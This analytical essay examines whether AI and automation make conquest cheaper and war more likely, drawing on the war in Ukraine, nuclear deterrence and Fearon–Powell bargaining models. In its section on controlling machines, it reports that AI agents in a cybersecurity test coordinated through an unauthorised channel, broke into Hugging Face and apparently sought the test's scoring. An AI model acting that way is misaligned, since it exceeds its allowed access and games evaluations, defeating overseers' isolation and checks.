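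Ukraine has an interest in publishing high figures, but independent Russian journalists have also found heavy losses, using a database that hackers took from Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) counts at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September 2026, and about 700,000 with the missing included. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) presents the same joint estimate and explains that many of the missing are probably dead.

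Ukraine's running total of Russian losses was 1,590,270 on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026). Subtracting October's losses leaves about 1,536,000 at the end of September, so nearly half would be deaths. In most modern wars the wounded outnumber the dead by much more. Either Ukraine's total omits many of the wounded, or drones often prevent Russia from evacuating them.

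By these estimates, Russia has already lost more men in its invasion than it would need at any one time to occupy a country of 30 million. The standard ratio for an occupation that size works out to 600,000 troops and police.

The war has also cost a lot of money. The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026), a Reuters report, puts planned defence spending for 2027 at 17.1 trillion roubles, or 203 billion dollars. That is about as much as the whole Ukrainian economy produced in 2021, the year before the full invasion. Russia would spend some of this money even in peacetime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated its military spending in 2021 at about 66 billion dollars, so the increase since then is about 137 billion. If Russia took a third of Ukraine's pre-war output, the share that Germany took from France, it would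 gain only about 67 billion, and it holds only about a fifth of the country, much of it in ruins.

Drones have made it hard for Russia to gather tanks and infantry for a large attack, because Ukrainian operators see them coming and can destroy a vehicle with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. To save men, Russia replaced mechanised attacks with small groups that slip between Ukrainian positions. The Ukrainian analyst Konstantin Mashovets told Al Jazeera that this method has also become less effective, because Ukraine has improved at finding the infiltrators and Russia has run short of men to send.

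Drones can also favour the attacker. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and artillery, and it won a war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Armenian forces had few drones and poor defences against them. Azerbaijan had the advantage because its machines were better than Armenia's, and the factor *m* in the break-even condition measures this advantage.

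When both sides add machines, the effect may depend on how many they already have. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that equal investments can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a front is 1,000 kilometres long and one drone crew can guard 5 kilometres of it. If each side has 100 crews, half the front is unguarded and the attacker can cross there unopposed. If each has 200, the defender can cover the entire front and the attacker has to fight wherever it crosses. The defender still needs reserves, because the attacker can concentrate its crews in one place.

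Robot infantry would save Russian lives, and a government that loses only machines may find it easier to continue a war. But Ukraine could use robots too, and the war would then depend more on which side had better factories and software. We can learn little from the fighting so far about an invader with a very large lead in AI, because neither Russia nor Ukraine has had one.

### Nuclear weapons

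No state has conquered the homeland of a nuclear power, but several have taken smaller pieces of land from one. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, and Ukraine captured about a thousand square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Britain, India and Russia all fought back with conventional forces. This suggests that nuclear weapons deter total conquest better than small seizures.

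The record is short and includes few nuclear powers. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), the political scientists Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, although earlier research had found a very large effect. But their test covers wars in general, and a limited war over a border puts much less at stake than an attempt to conquer a whole country.

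Cheaper occupation would do little to make attacking a nuclear power profitable. In the earlier example, automated policing raised the conqueror's profit to 20 a year. Suppose the conqueror's own economy produces 1,000 a year and nuclear retaliation would cost it ten years of output, or 10,000. Even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would then have an expected cost of 100, or five years of profit, before counting the lives lost.

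AI would matter more if it enabled a conqueror to destroy the victim's weapons first. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors have already made nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. AI could add to this by searching satellite and radar data for mobile launchers and submarines. But a first strike has to be almost perfect. If the victim has 200 separate weapons, the attacker's chances look like this:

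| Chance of destroying each weapon | Weapons expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The table assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. But a single breakthrough, such as a way to find every submarine or knock out the command system, could let the attacker destroy or disable many weapons at once. The attacker could also try to shoot down the weapons that survived. The victim, in turn, could build more launchers and decoys, or prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether even superintelligence could overcome such countermeasures. No public test can settle this, and an attacker would have trouble knowing in advance whether its plan would work.

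Nuclear weapons also protect conquerors, because a nuclear-armed state that attacks a country without them faces less danger of outside intervention. Western governments have given Ukraine weapons and money but have not sent their armies to fight Russia, in large part because they fear nuclear war. In a multipolar AI world, deterrence might protect the strongest powers from each other while leaving smaller countries exposed.

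### Attacks on the conqueror's civilians

Gartzke predicts that resisters would attack the conqueror's own civilians. He bases this on a theory of how wars end, in which a war usually continues until one side decides that what it is fighting for is not worth the losses. Losing robots puts little pressure on their owner and shows little about how much more the owner would endure.

Sending robots may also make their owner look easy to frighten, because it suggests that the owner is sensitive to casualties and perhaps does not care much about the war. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw US troops. Resisters might expect that killing a similar number of the owner's civilians would end an automated occupation.

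Under this theory, automation could also help the conqueror. Some resisters will refuse to kill civilians, and Gartzke thinks they will have to concede. He notes that a seemingly neutral ban on attacking civilians favours the side with better technology, because its opponent has no other targets. Automation could therefore lead to quick submission in some places and long terrorist campaigns in others. As Gartzke acknowledges, nobody has fought a war without human combatants, so his predictions are untested.

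Evidence on whether attacks on civilians work is mixed. Robert Pape's *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) found that about half of the suicide campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2001 won at least some concessions. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) found that 28 terrorist groups achieved only 7 per cent of their policy aims, and that groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms suggests that the victims of these groups saw no point in concessions because they concluded that the attackers wanted to destroy their society. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by invading Afghanistan.

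Attacks that fail politically can still do a conqueror great damage. The 9/11 Commission estimated that al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the September 11 plot, a tiny fraction of the damage it caused. Drones make it easier to attack a large country from inside. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 of them in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bomber bases as far away as Siberia. The same method could be used to attack a city.

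Russia's campaign shows how hard it is to protect civilians from mass-produced weapons. Ukraine said in early December 2026 that it was stopping 83 per cent of Russian drones. Russia launched about 1,960 at Ukrainian cities in one week, so at that rate more than 300 would have got through. Missiles and drones also hit Kyiv's bridges and stopped all transport across the river for several hours. Cole reports that the Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia intensified its long-range strikes because it was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them. This resembles the shift that Gartzke predicts, though Russia turned to cities while it could still target many Ukrainian soldiers.

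Most conquered peoples would have far fewer weapons than Russia, and a conqueror could use AI to monitor its borders and cities for attackers. The conqueror's own citizens would then live under some of the surveillance built for the occupied country. Exiles and foreign supporters would be harder to watch, especially if another state armed them.

### Small seizures and the norm against conquest

Other states can punish a conqueror even when its victim cannot. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and in 2025 the alliance's members agreed to raise their spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Russia kept fighting, but it now faces a larger and better-armed alliance.

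Many scholars think such reactions enforce a norm that states may not take each other's territory by force. Mark Zacher made this case in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), trace the norm to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. They calculate that an average state used to suffer a conquest about once in a human lifetime, but only once or twice in a thousand years after 1948.

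Dan Altman disputes this history in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020). Using a more complete list of attempted conquests, he found that states had mostly stopped trying to conquer whole countries but continued to seize parts of them. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often used a *fait accompli*, seizing a small area and leaving the victim to decide whether to fight for it, in the hope that it would not. States increasingly chose targets with few inhabitants and no garrison, because taking them was less likely to provoke a war.

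Altman reasons that a norm against taking territory should have reduced these small seizures too. Since they did not decline, he concludes that states mainly avoid aggression likely to cause a war. Defenders of the norm can reply that large conquests lead to war partly because outsiders intervene. Kuwait's army could not have driven Iraq out in 1991, and the coalition that did justified its war partly by the rule against annexation. Altman's evidence weakens the claim that the norm protects every border, but it leaves open how much the norm discourages the conquest of whole countries.

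Automation could make small seizures more tempting. A state might land robots on an empty island without risking any soldiers, and the victim might hesitate to start a war over it. But the victim could put cheap robots there first. It might also be more willing to fight back, since it could destroy the invader's machines without killing anyone. Countries that can afford automated garrisons could thus protect many of the undefended targets that Altman describes.

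The norm against conquest has lost support from the United States, which once did the most to enforce it. In October 2022, 143 countries in the UN General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's annexations, and 5 voted against. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a resolution that again called for Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. It passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. American peace proposals later that year would have let Russia keep much of the territory it had taken. President Trump also said he wanted Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and refused for months to rule out taking it by force.

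In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him over Greenland, and some of them sent small groups of soldiers there. He then said he would not use force and dropped the tariff threat. That same month, the United States showed it was willing to use force against a government it opposed when its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, though it annexed no territory. A conqueror can now expect less united condemnation than in 2022, but it must still expect some states to arm its victims or join forces against it because they fear being next, whatever they think of the norm against conquest.

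AI could strengthen or weaken this kind of punishment. A country that produced nearly everything at home with machines would suffer less from sanctions, though it would be vulnerable if foreigners supplied its chips. Outsiders might be more willing to help a victim if they could send robots instead of soldiers, but a fast conquest would give them less time to decide.

### Keeping control of the machines

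Even a conqueror with no outside enemies would have to trust its machines. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that people expect too much of military AI because they see it as a substitute for soldiers and overlook the other things it needs, which economists call complements. An automated occupation would need current maps, accurate records, repair crews and clear rules about whom to stop, just as replacing horses with cars required roads, repair shops and petrol stations.

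*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay, explains why some of these complements are scarce in war. AI systems predict, for example, whether a vehicle is hostile. Good predictions need good data, and acting on them requires judgement about what matters, such as how many civilians an attack may endanger. Automation works best where data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, but enemies spoil data by hiding and using decoys, and officers often disagree about aims. An army can adapt by standardising its procedures, but Lindsay warns that this creates administrative complexity that the army may struggle to manage.

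His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American project to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. The system would have had to be automatic because people could not react fast enough. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 and argued that nobody could trust the system's software, since its first realistic test would be a nuclear war.

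The war in Ukraine partly answers Lindsay's argument, because it has produced a great deal of data. Reuters reported that by late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, which developers could use to train AI. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that software which guides a drone through its final approach can raise its chance of hitting from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. General-purpose models also need fewer examples of each new task than older systems did. But steering towards a target that a person has already chosen is a narrow task with a clear aim, so Bondar's figures are consistent with Lindsay's argument.

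The routine work of an occupation should be easier to automate than a battle, and daily use would constantly test the software, unlike a missile shield's. Scale is the harder problem, because even rare errors add up. Suppose 100,000 armed robots patrol a country day and night, and each wrongly shoots someone only once in a million hours. Together they would work 876 million hours a year and wrongly shoot 876 people, more than two a day.

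Errors by robots would be especially dangerous if many robots made them at once. In 1857 Britain could use regiments from the Punjab against mutineers from Bengal, but robots that run copies of one model might all share the same flaw, and an enemy who found it could disable or capture the whole force. A conqueror could reduce this risk by using several different models, but the force would then need more maintenance and coordinate less well.

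AI agents have already coordinated outside the limits their developers set. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They were not trying to overthrow anyone, and a hacking test differs greatly from patrolling conquered territory. Still, the case shows that large groups of agents can pursue an aim nobody gave them, and that attempts to isolate them may fail.

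An automated army that a conqueror could not fully trust might be most dangerous at home. The conqueror could reduce the danger by keeping people in charge of every shot, or by using simple software that does only what its programmers specified. But human control requires labour and simple software can do less of the work, so the conqueror would have to give up some of the savings from automation to keep control.

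### The direction of each cost

| Cost | Probable effect of automation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invading a country with comparable machines | Fewer soldiers' lives in time, but no clear fall in total cost | Good for drones with human operators, weak for autonomous armies |
| Invading a country with much weaker machines | Lower | Moderate, mainly from Nagorno-Karabakh |
| Nuclear retaliation | Little change unless a first strike becomes almost perfect | Moderate that arsenals deter total conquest, speculative on AI |
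| Attacks on the conqueror's civilians | Probably higher where people keep resisting | Mostly theory, with mixed evidence on terrorism |
| Sanctions and hostile alliances | Unclear, since machines reduce the need for trade but make it easier to arm the victim | Good that other states react, weak on AI |
| Control of the conqueror's machines | Higher as the conqueror delegates more | Moderate for software agents, weak for armed robots |

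## How falling occupation costs shrink the bargaining range

A fall in the cost of conquest does not by itself explain why a war would happen. As the earlier example of a yearly tribute showed, a deal can leave both sides better off than war even when conquest would be profitable. By contrast, a traditional view of war described by Lake and Wan (2025) holds that states fight because the winner gains something valuable, such as territory or access to a market.

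Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built the standard model of this puzzle. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can go to war at a cost of $20 for an even chance of winning it all. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

In general, let the prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability p, and let war cost the two sides c_A and c_B. War is worth p − c_A to A, which accepts any larger share. It is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, which will therefore concede any share up to p + c_B. The width of the range is

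c_A + c_B

so a range exists whenever war costs anything. A stronger A can expect a larger share, but its strength does not affect the width.

The result rests on three assumptions. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not be risk-seeking, though Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception. The prize must be divisible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one proposed dividing it by having the candidates alternate. Fearon thinks states can divide most prizes by paying each other or bringing in other issues, and that domestic politics is usually the obstacle when they fail.

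### Adding an occupation

The winner in this model gets the whole prize at once, while a real conqueror has to hold it and make it pay. Fearon's cost term is broad enough to include the occupation, but separating it out shows what automation would change. Let v be the share of the prize that A can extract if it wins and o the occupation cost, counted over the whole occupation as a fraction of the prize. Let f_A and f_B be the costs of fighting. War is then worth

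p(v − o) − f_A

to A. B keeps everything if it wins and loses everything if it is beaten, so it still concedes up to p + f_B. The width of the range becomes

p(1 − v) + p·o + f_A + f_B

Each term is a loss that a peaceful deal would avoid. The first is what A fails to extract, because people hide it, destroy it or never produce it. The second is the cost of the garrison and administration. Both losses occur only if A wins, so p multiplies them.

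In the following example, A wins with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.05. Without automation, A can extract half the prize, close to the share of French output that Germany took in 1943. The other values are invented.

| | v | o | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Automated policing only | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.65 | 0.412 |
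| Automated production only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.478 | 0.65 | 0.172 |

With both kinds of automation, the bargaining range shrinks by two-thirds, entirely because A becomes harder to satisfy. Even if A could extract everything and occupy at no cost, the range would still be 0.1, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting.

The size of the bargaining range depends on the assumption that B loses everything in defeat. If B's people kept whatever A could not extract, the range would start narrower, at 0.22, and shrink to 0.112. But defeat could also be worse than losing the prize. A conqueror that does not need the inhabitants might expel or kill them, and B would concede more to avoid that. If this danger added 0.3 to B's loss in defeat, B would concede up to 0.83, and the range with both kinds of automation would widen to 0.352. Automation could therefore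 leave more room for a deal by making conquest worse for its victims, although frightened victims might also fight harder.

### First a demand, not a war

Suppose A already holds 0.4 of the prize. Without automation, war is worth only 0.13 to A, so B can safely ignore A's threats. With both kinds of automation, war is worth 0.478, so A would rather fight than keep its current share. Neither kind is enough alone in this example, because war would then be worth 0.238 or 0.37, both less than the 0.4 A already holds.

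Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. In his model, war never occurs when both sides know each other's costs. The satisfied state offers just enough for the other to accept, which here means raising A's share from 0.4 to 0.478. If A can instead make a single final demand, it can get 0.65. B therefore loses between 0.078 and 0.25 of the prize without a war, so a count of wars would not include this loss.

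In Powell's model, the danger of war depends on the gap between what each side has and what it could expect to get by force. The danger is lowest when the two match, whether the states are equally strong or very unequal. Lower occupation costs can open such a gap without changing the balance of military power. In the example, A's chance of victory stays at 0.6, but winning becomes worth more.

B can try to close the gap by making itself less valuable to A. If B convinces A that it would wreck or lock enough of its machines to bring v back down to 0.5, war is worth 0.238 to A, and A's threat of war is again not credible. B gains only if A believes this, since actually wrecking the machines would hurt B too.

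Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, expect lower costs of fighting to have a similar effect. Some disputes that were not worth a war before will become worth one, so strong states may threaten weak ones over smaller matters. They expect much less change where the opponent can still do heavy damage. This is consistent with the example, where war would be worth only 0.028 to A, even with both kinds of automation, if B's retaliation raised A's cost of fighting from 0.05 to 0.5.

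Robots may not lower the political cost of war as much as the military cost. The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023) tested whether robotic technology made the Russian public more willing to support an intervention in a hypothetical scenario. It found no significant effect, and moral arguments made the most difference. One survey scenario cannot settle the question, and people might answer differently after seeing a war with few casualties on their own side.

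### When A does not know B's costs

So far each side has known exactly what the other would accept. Fearon argues that rational states can still go to war if they have private information and a reason to lie about it, or if they face a commitment problem.

To see how private information can cause a war, suppose A knows only that B's cost of fighting is between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts or fights. B will always accept a demand of p, because fighting would leave it no better off. If A demands a little more, p + y, B fights whenever its cost is below y, which happens with probability y/0.4.

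A must weigh a better deal against a greater risk of war. Let a be the difference between p and what war is worth to A:

a = p(1 − v + o) + f_A

If A raises its demand by a tiny amount, it gains that amount when B accepts, which has a probability of (0.4 − y)/0.4. But for each unit by which A raises the demand, the chance of war rises by 1/0.4, and war costs A the difference between its demand and its war payoff, y + a. A should stop raising its demand when the gain equals the loss:

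0.4 − y = y + a

This gives y = (0.4 − a)/2, so the chance of war is

(1 − a/0.4)/2

If a exceeds 0.4, A does best to demand only p, and there is no war. The formula is a special case of one that Fearon proves for a broad range of beliefs about B's costs. Applied to the four cases above, it gives these results:

| | a | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.47 | 0.600 | 0% |
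| Automated policing only | 0.362 | 0.619 | 5% |
| Automated production only | 0.23 | 0.685 | 21% |
| Both | 0.122 | 0.739 | 35% |

A was cautious when occupation was expensive. Once A has less to lose from a refusal, it demands more, and sometimes B turns out to be willing to fight. A gains little by taking this risk. With both kinds of automation, its final demand is worth 0.648 on average, including the cases that end in war, compared with 0.6 for the demand that B would always accept.

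In the game, a refusal automatically means war. That assumption makes sense if A seizes something first and leaves B to decide whether to fight for it. It makes less sense if A only issues an ultimatum, because an A that holds 0.4 and expects 0.13 from war would back down if B refused.

Powell's version lets the dissatisfied state decide whether to attack. Suppose A holds 0.4, B's cost of fighting is 0.05, and B knows only that A's is between 0 and 0.4. Without automation, war is worth at most 0.18 to A, so it never attacks. With both kinds of automation, war is worth 0.528 minus A's cost of fighting, so A attacks if that cost is below 0.128, which has a 32 per cent chance. B could reduce this risk by offering A more, but in this example B would lose more from the concession than it gained, because A would usually have kept the peace anyway. The risk therefore rises from zero to about a third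 under either set of rules.

### When both sides' costs fall

The chance of war in the final-demand game depends on the ratio between a and B's highest possible cost. If technology halves both, a falls from 0.122 to 0.061 and B's highest possible cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The bargaining range is then half as wide, but the chance of war stays at 35 per cent. A narrower range therefore does not always make war more likely.

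If only B's costs fall, war becomes less likely. With A's cost still at 0.122 and B's cost between 0 and 0.2, the chance of war is about 20 per cent. If B's cost is at most 0.1, there is no war, because A knows that B would resist a demand even slightly above 0.6 and so demands only 0.6.

If several powers have comparable AI, robot soldiers could lower the costs of war for both attacker and defender, and an existing risk of war might then hardly change. But only the winner of a conquest bears the costs of occupation, so automated policing and production mainly reduce A's costs. In this model, automation is most dangerous when it helps the conqueror govern and exploit territory without lowering the victim's cost of fighting.

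### Why B cannot simply tell A

A could avoid the gamble if B told it the truth about B's costs of war. But B would claim to be ready for war even if it dreaded one, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not choose its demands at random.

He illustrates the problem with July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Germany also hid how strongly it was backing Austria, to avoid looking like the aggressor.

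A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would find too expensive, such as mobilising troops. But this can also make war more likely, because a government that has staked its reputation on such a step may find it hard to back down.

States can also disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew more than Russia did about the quality of the Japanese army. A state with such private information may not want to share it, because the other side could use it to prepare.

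When occupation is expensive, the two sides can often reach a deal despite such disagreements. In the earlier example, with fighting costs of 0.05 on each side, suppose both A and B put their own chance of victory at 60 per cent. B then concedes up to 0.45. Without automation, A accepts anything above 0.13, so many deals are possible. With both kinds of automation, A wants at least 0.478, so no deal is possible. If A's estimate stays at 60 per cent, the bargaining range disappears when B puts its own chance above about 92 per cent without automation, or above about 57 per cent with it.

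### What machines reveal when they fight

Fighting can eventually correct these mistakes, because it shows each side how strong the other is and how much it will endure. Gartzke argues that war between machines reveals each side's strength much better than its willingness to suffer. He contrasts it with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a simulated war and then kill the citizens whom the computer lists as casualties. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer but not which had the better army.

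Gartzke adds that governments can often predict what machines will cost them. If both sides know the price of the robots they are likely to lose, they can allow for it in a deal before the war. Any war that still breaks out is probably about something less certain, such as how much each side values the territory or how many deaths it would accept. Destroying more robots reveals little about either, and the loser can build replacements instead of giving in. He therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent but less decisive. He cites as precedents the short wars between Israel and its neighbours and between India and Pakistan, which did not settle the underlying disputes because the losers had not suffered enough to accept the result.

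This argument is strongest when the winner needs the loser to agree to something. A conqueror that can occupy the whole country does not have to convince anyone of its resolve. Gartzke notes that wars are short where the stronger side is willing and able to conquer, and that the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq succeeded quickly. The occupations that followed lasted much longer. If machines also made occupation cheap, as he suggests they might, a strong state could end more of its wars by taking over the loser's country. His prediction of long wars is more convincing for opponents of similar strength, since neither can occupy the other.

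Experts also disagree about whether cheap weapons weaken a threat. A study by Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, quoted in Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), found that armed drones can do great damage to terrorists but make it harder to send clear, credible threats and promises of restraint. The political scientist Amy Zegart takes the opposite view in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. She thinks drones can show resolve because a country can afford to keep using them. A threat to send ground troops is more expensive to carry out, so the target may doubt that the country will keep it up.

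Sterbenz and Trager offer a way to reconcile these views. To make a threat credible, a state needs to sacrifice only in proportion to what it would lose in the war. If a strong state can attack a weak one with almost no losses, the weak state has little reason to doubt the threat, and moving some drones to the border may be enough. Against an opponent that can hit back hard, moving the same drones proves very little, and a government might have to put its own soldiers in danger to show that it is serious, even if robots could do their jobs.

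The strong state may still have trouble showing what it really cares about. Diplomats often gain credibility by taking a risk, such as making a demand that could drive an opponent into a hostile alliance. Sterbenz and Trager argue that there is little risk to take when the other side is too weak to do much harm. They expect strong states to rely more on a reputation for carrying out threats, which gives these states a reason to fight over minor issues they would otherwise drop. The weak state may also want to protect its reputation.

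### Whether AI could forecast the war instead

If AI could predict how a war would go, the two sides might not have to fight to find out. How much this would help depends on why they disagree about the likely outcome. They may be keeping secrets from each other, or they may read the same facts differently because the implications are hard to work out. Fearon suspects that the second problem may matter more than his theory assumes. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that it was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case in which they did. Better analysis could help with the second problem even if neither side revealed anything.

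AI would help less with secrets, because states would have more reason to protect them. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum essay, argues that better prediction would probably reduce the risk of war between a great power and a small one, but not between great powers, because rivals have an incentive to create uncertainty and defeat each other's forecasts. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, similarly recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other things. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, another forum essay, adds that a state whose AI improved very quickly would know much more about its own power than its rivals did, and might hide the work to avoid a pre-emptive attack.

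Good forecasts can also prevent a war by helping the stronger side demand more. In the final-demand game with both kinds of automation, A faces a 35 per cent chance of war because B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If AI narrowed that range to 0.15–0.25, A would do best to demand 0.75, and B would always accept. This would remove the risk of war but leave B with only a quarter of the prize. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* accordingly treats the ability to process information as part of a state's bargaining power. B therefore has a reason to keep A uncertain about its cost, even though that uncertainty might lead to war.

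AI might also help governments understand their own interests. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which two sides keep escalating until one backs down or a disaster ruins both. Neither side controls when the disaster comes, and each is unsure how much it would gain by winning. They find that if two evenly matched sides both learn more about their own stakes, the crisis is more likely to end peacefully. A side that discovers it has little to gain backs down sooner, and one with a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because the crisis ends as soon as either side gives in. But if the two sides start out unequal, giving better information to only one of them can make disaster more likely.

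Higher stakes make a peaceful end less likely, and cheaper occupation would raise the stakes by making victory more valuable. The model's formulas allow a rough comparison between this effect and that of better information. Let the payoff from backing down safely be 1, and suppose each side's estimate of its extra gain from prevailing is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of a peaceful end is then about 84 per cent. If better information spreads the estimates out between 0 and 1, with the same average, the chance rises to 87 per cent. If the possible gains then double, so that the estimates run from 0 to 2, it falls to 79 per cent. In this example, the higher stakes more than cancel the benefit of better information. However, the two sides in the model can only escalate or give in, while real governments could also offer each other a compromise.

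## When conquest leaves both sides more to divide than armed peace

Knowing more about an opponent does not always make peace easier. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. While British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they made concessions, hoping to satisfy him. As they became more certain of his aims, they became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the prime minister that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

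Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance of the other side, because after a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell looks for the explanation in commitment problems, where one side could not be held to a deal later.

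He thinks this even explains wars over things that nobody can divide. Two states that want the same holy city could toss a coin, weighted to match each side's chance of winning a war. Both would prefer this to fighting, because they would have the same chance of getting the city without the deaths and destruction of a war. But the loser of the toss would still have its army and could refuse to give up the city.

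### When power is about to shift

Suppose A is stronger than B today but expects B to overtake it. To prevent a war, B has to offer A as much as A could win by fighting. B can hand over this year's income, but it can only promise to hand over the rest later. Once B is stronger, it will break any promise that leaves it with less than it could get by force. A foresees this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage. In Powell's model, war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, the value that peace would save.

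The earlier bargaining example shows how the occupation cost affects this condition. As before, war is worth p(v − o) − f_A to A, where p is A's chance of winning, v the share it could extract, o the occupation cost and f_A its cost of fighting. If A's chance is about to fall by Δ, B will later concede at most p − Δ + f_B. When both sides are patient enough that one year's income hardly matters, A prefers to attack now if

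Δ > p(1 − v) + p·o + f_A + f_B

The right-hand side is the width of the bargaining range, so anything that narrows the range also reduces the shift in power needed to cause a war. With the same numbers as before, and A starting with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the thresholds are:

| | Fall in A's chance that triggers an attack | A attacks if its chance will drop below |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 52 points | 8% |
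| Automated policing only | 41 points | 19% |
| Automated production only | 28 points | 32% |
| Both | 17 points | 43% |

Without automation, A would attack only if it expected to become almost helpless, but with both kinds of automation, it would attack to avoid becoming slightly weaker than B.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 60 to 30 per cent in one year, A would attack in the fully automated case. If it fell by three points a year for ten years, B could compensate A for each year's loss out of that year's income, and A would have no reason to fight.

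### How quickly AI could shift power

Rearmament has usually taken years. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945 and that he meant to act by then. A state with better AI might gain an advantage much faster, because it can copy new software to every compatible machine it owns. One such improvement can matter a great deal, as Ukraine's drone guidance software shows. If AI also sped up AI research, a small lead could grow before the other side caught up.

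Power may shift slowly even if AI progresses fast, because rivals may copy an advance within months and an army still needs factories to build its robots. Nuclear weapons limit the shift further. If B's retaliation raised A's cost of fighting from 0.05 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, the threshold in the fully automated case would rise from 17 points to 62. A's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 60 points, so A would not attack even if it expected to be helpless later.

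An advantage to striking first creates a similar danger without any change in either side's forces. Suppose each side has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and 40 per cent if it waits. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, each side can expect 54 per cent of it from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. If war destroys 30 per cent, each can expect only 42 per cent, so an even split can hold. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. AI could increase the advantage if a cyberattack could disable the other side's machines before they moved.

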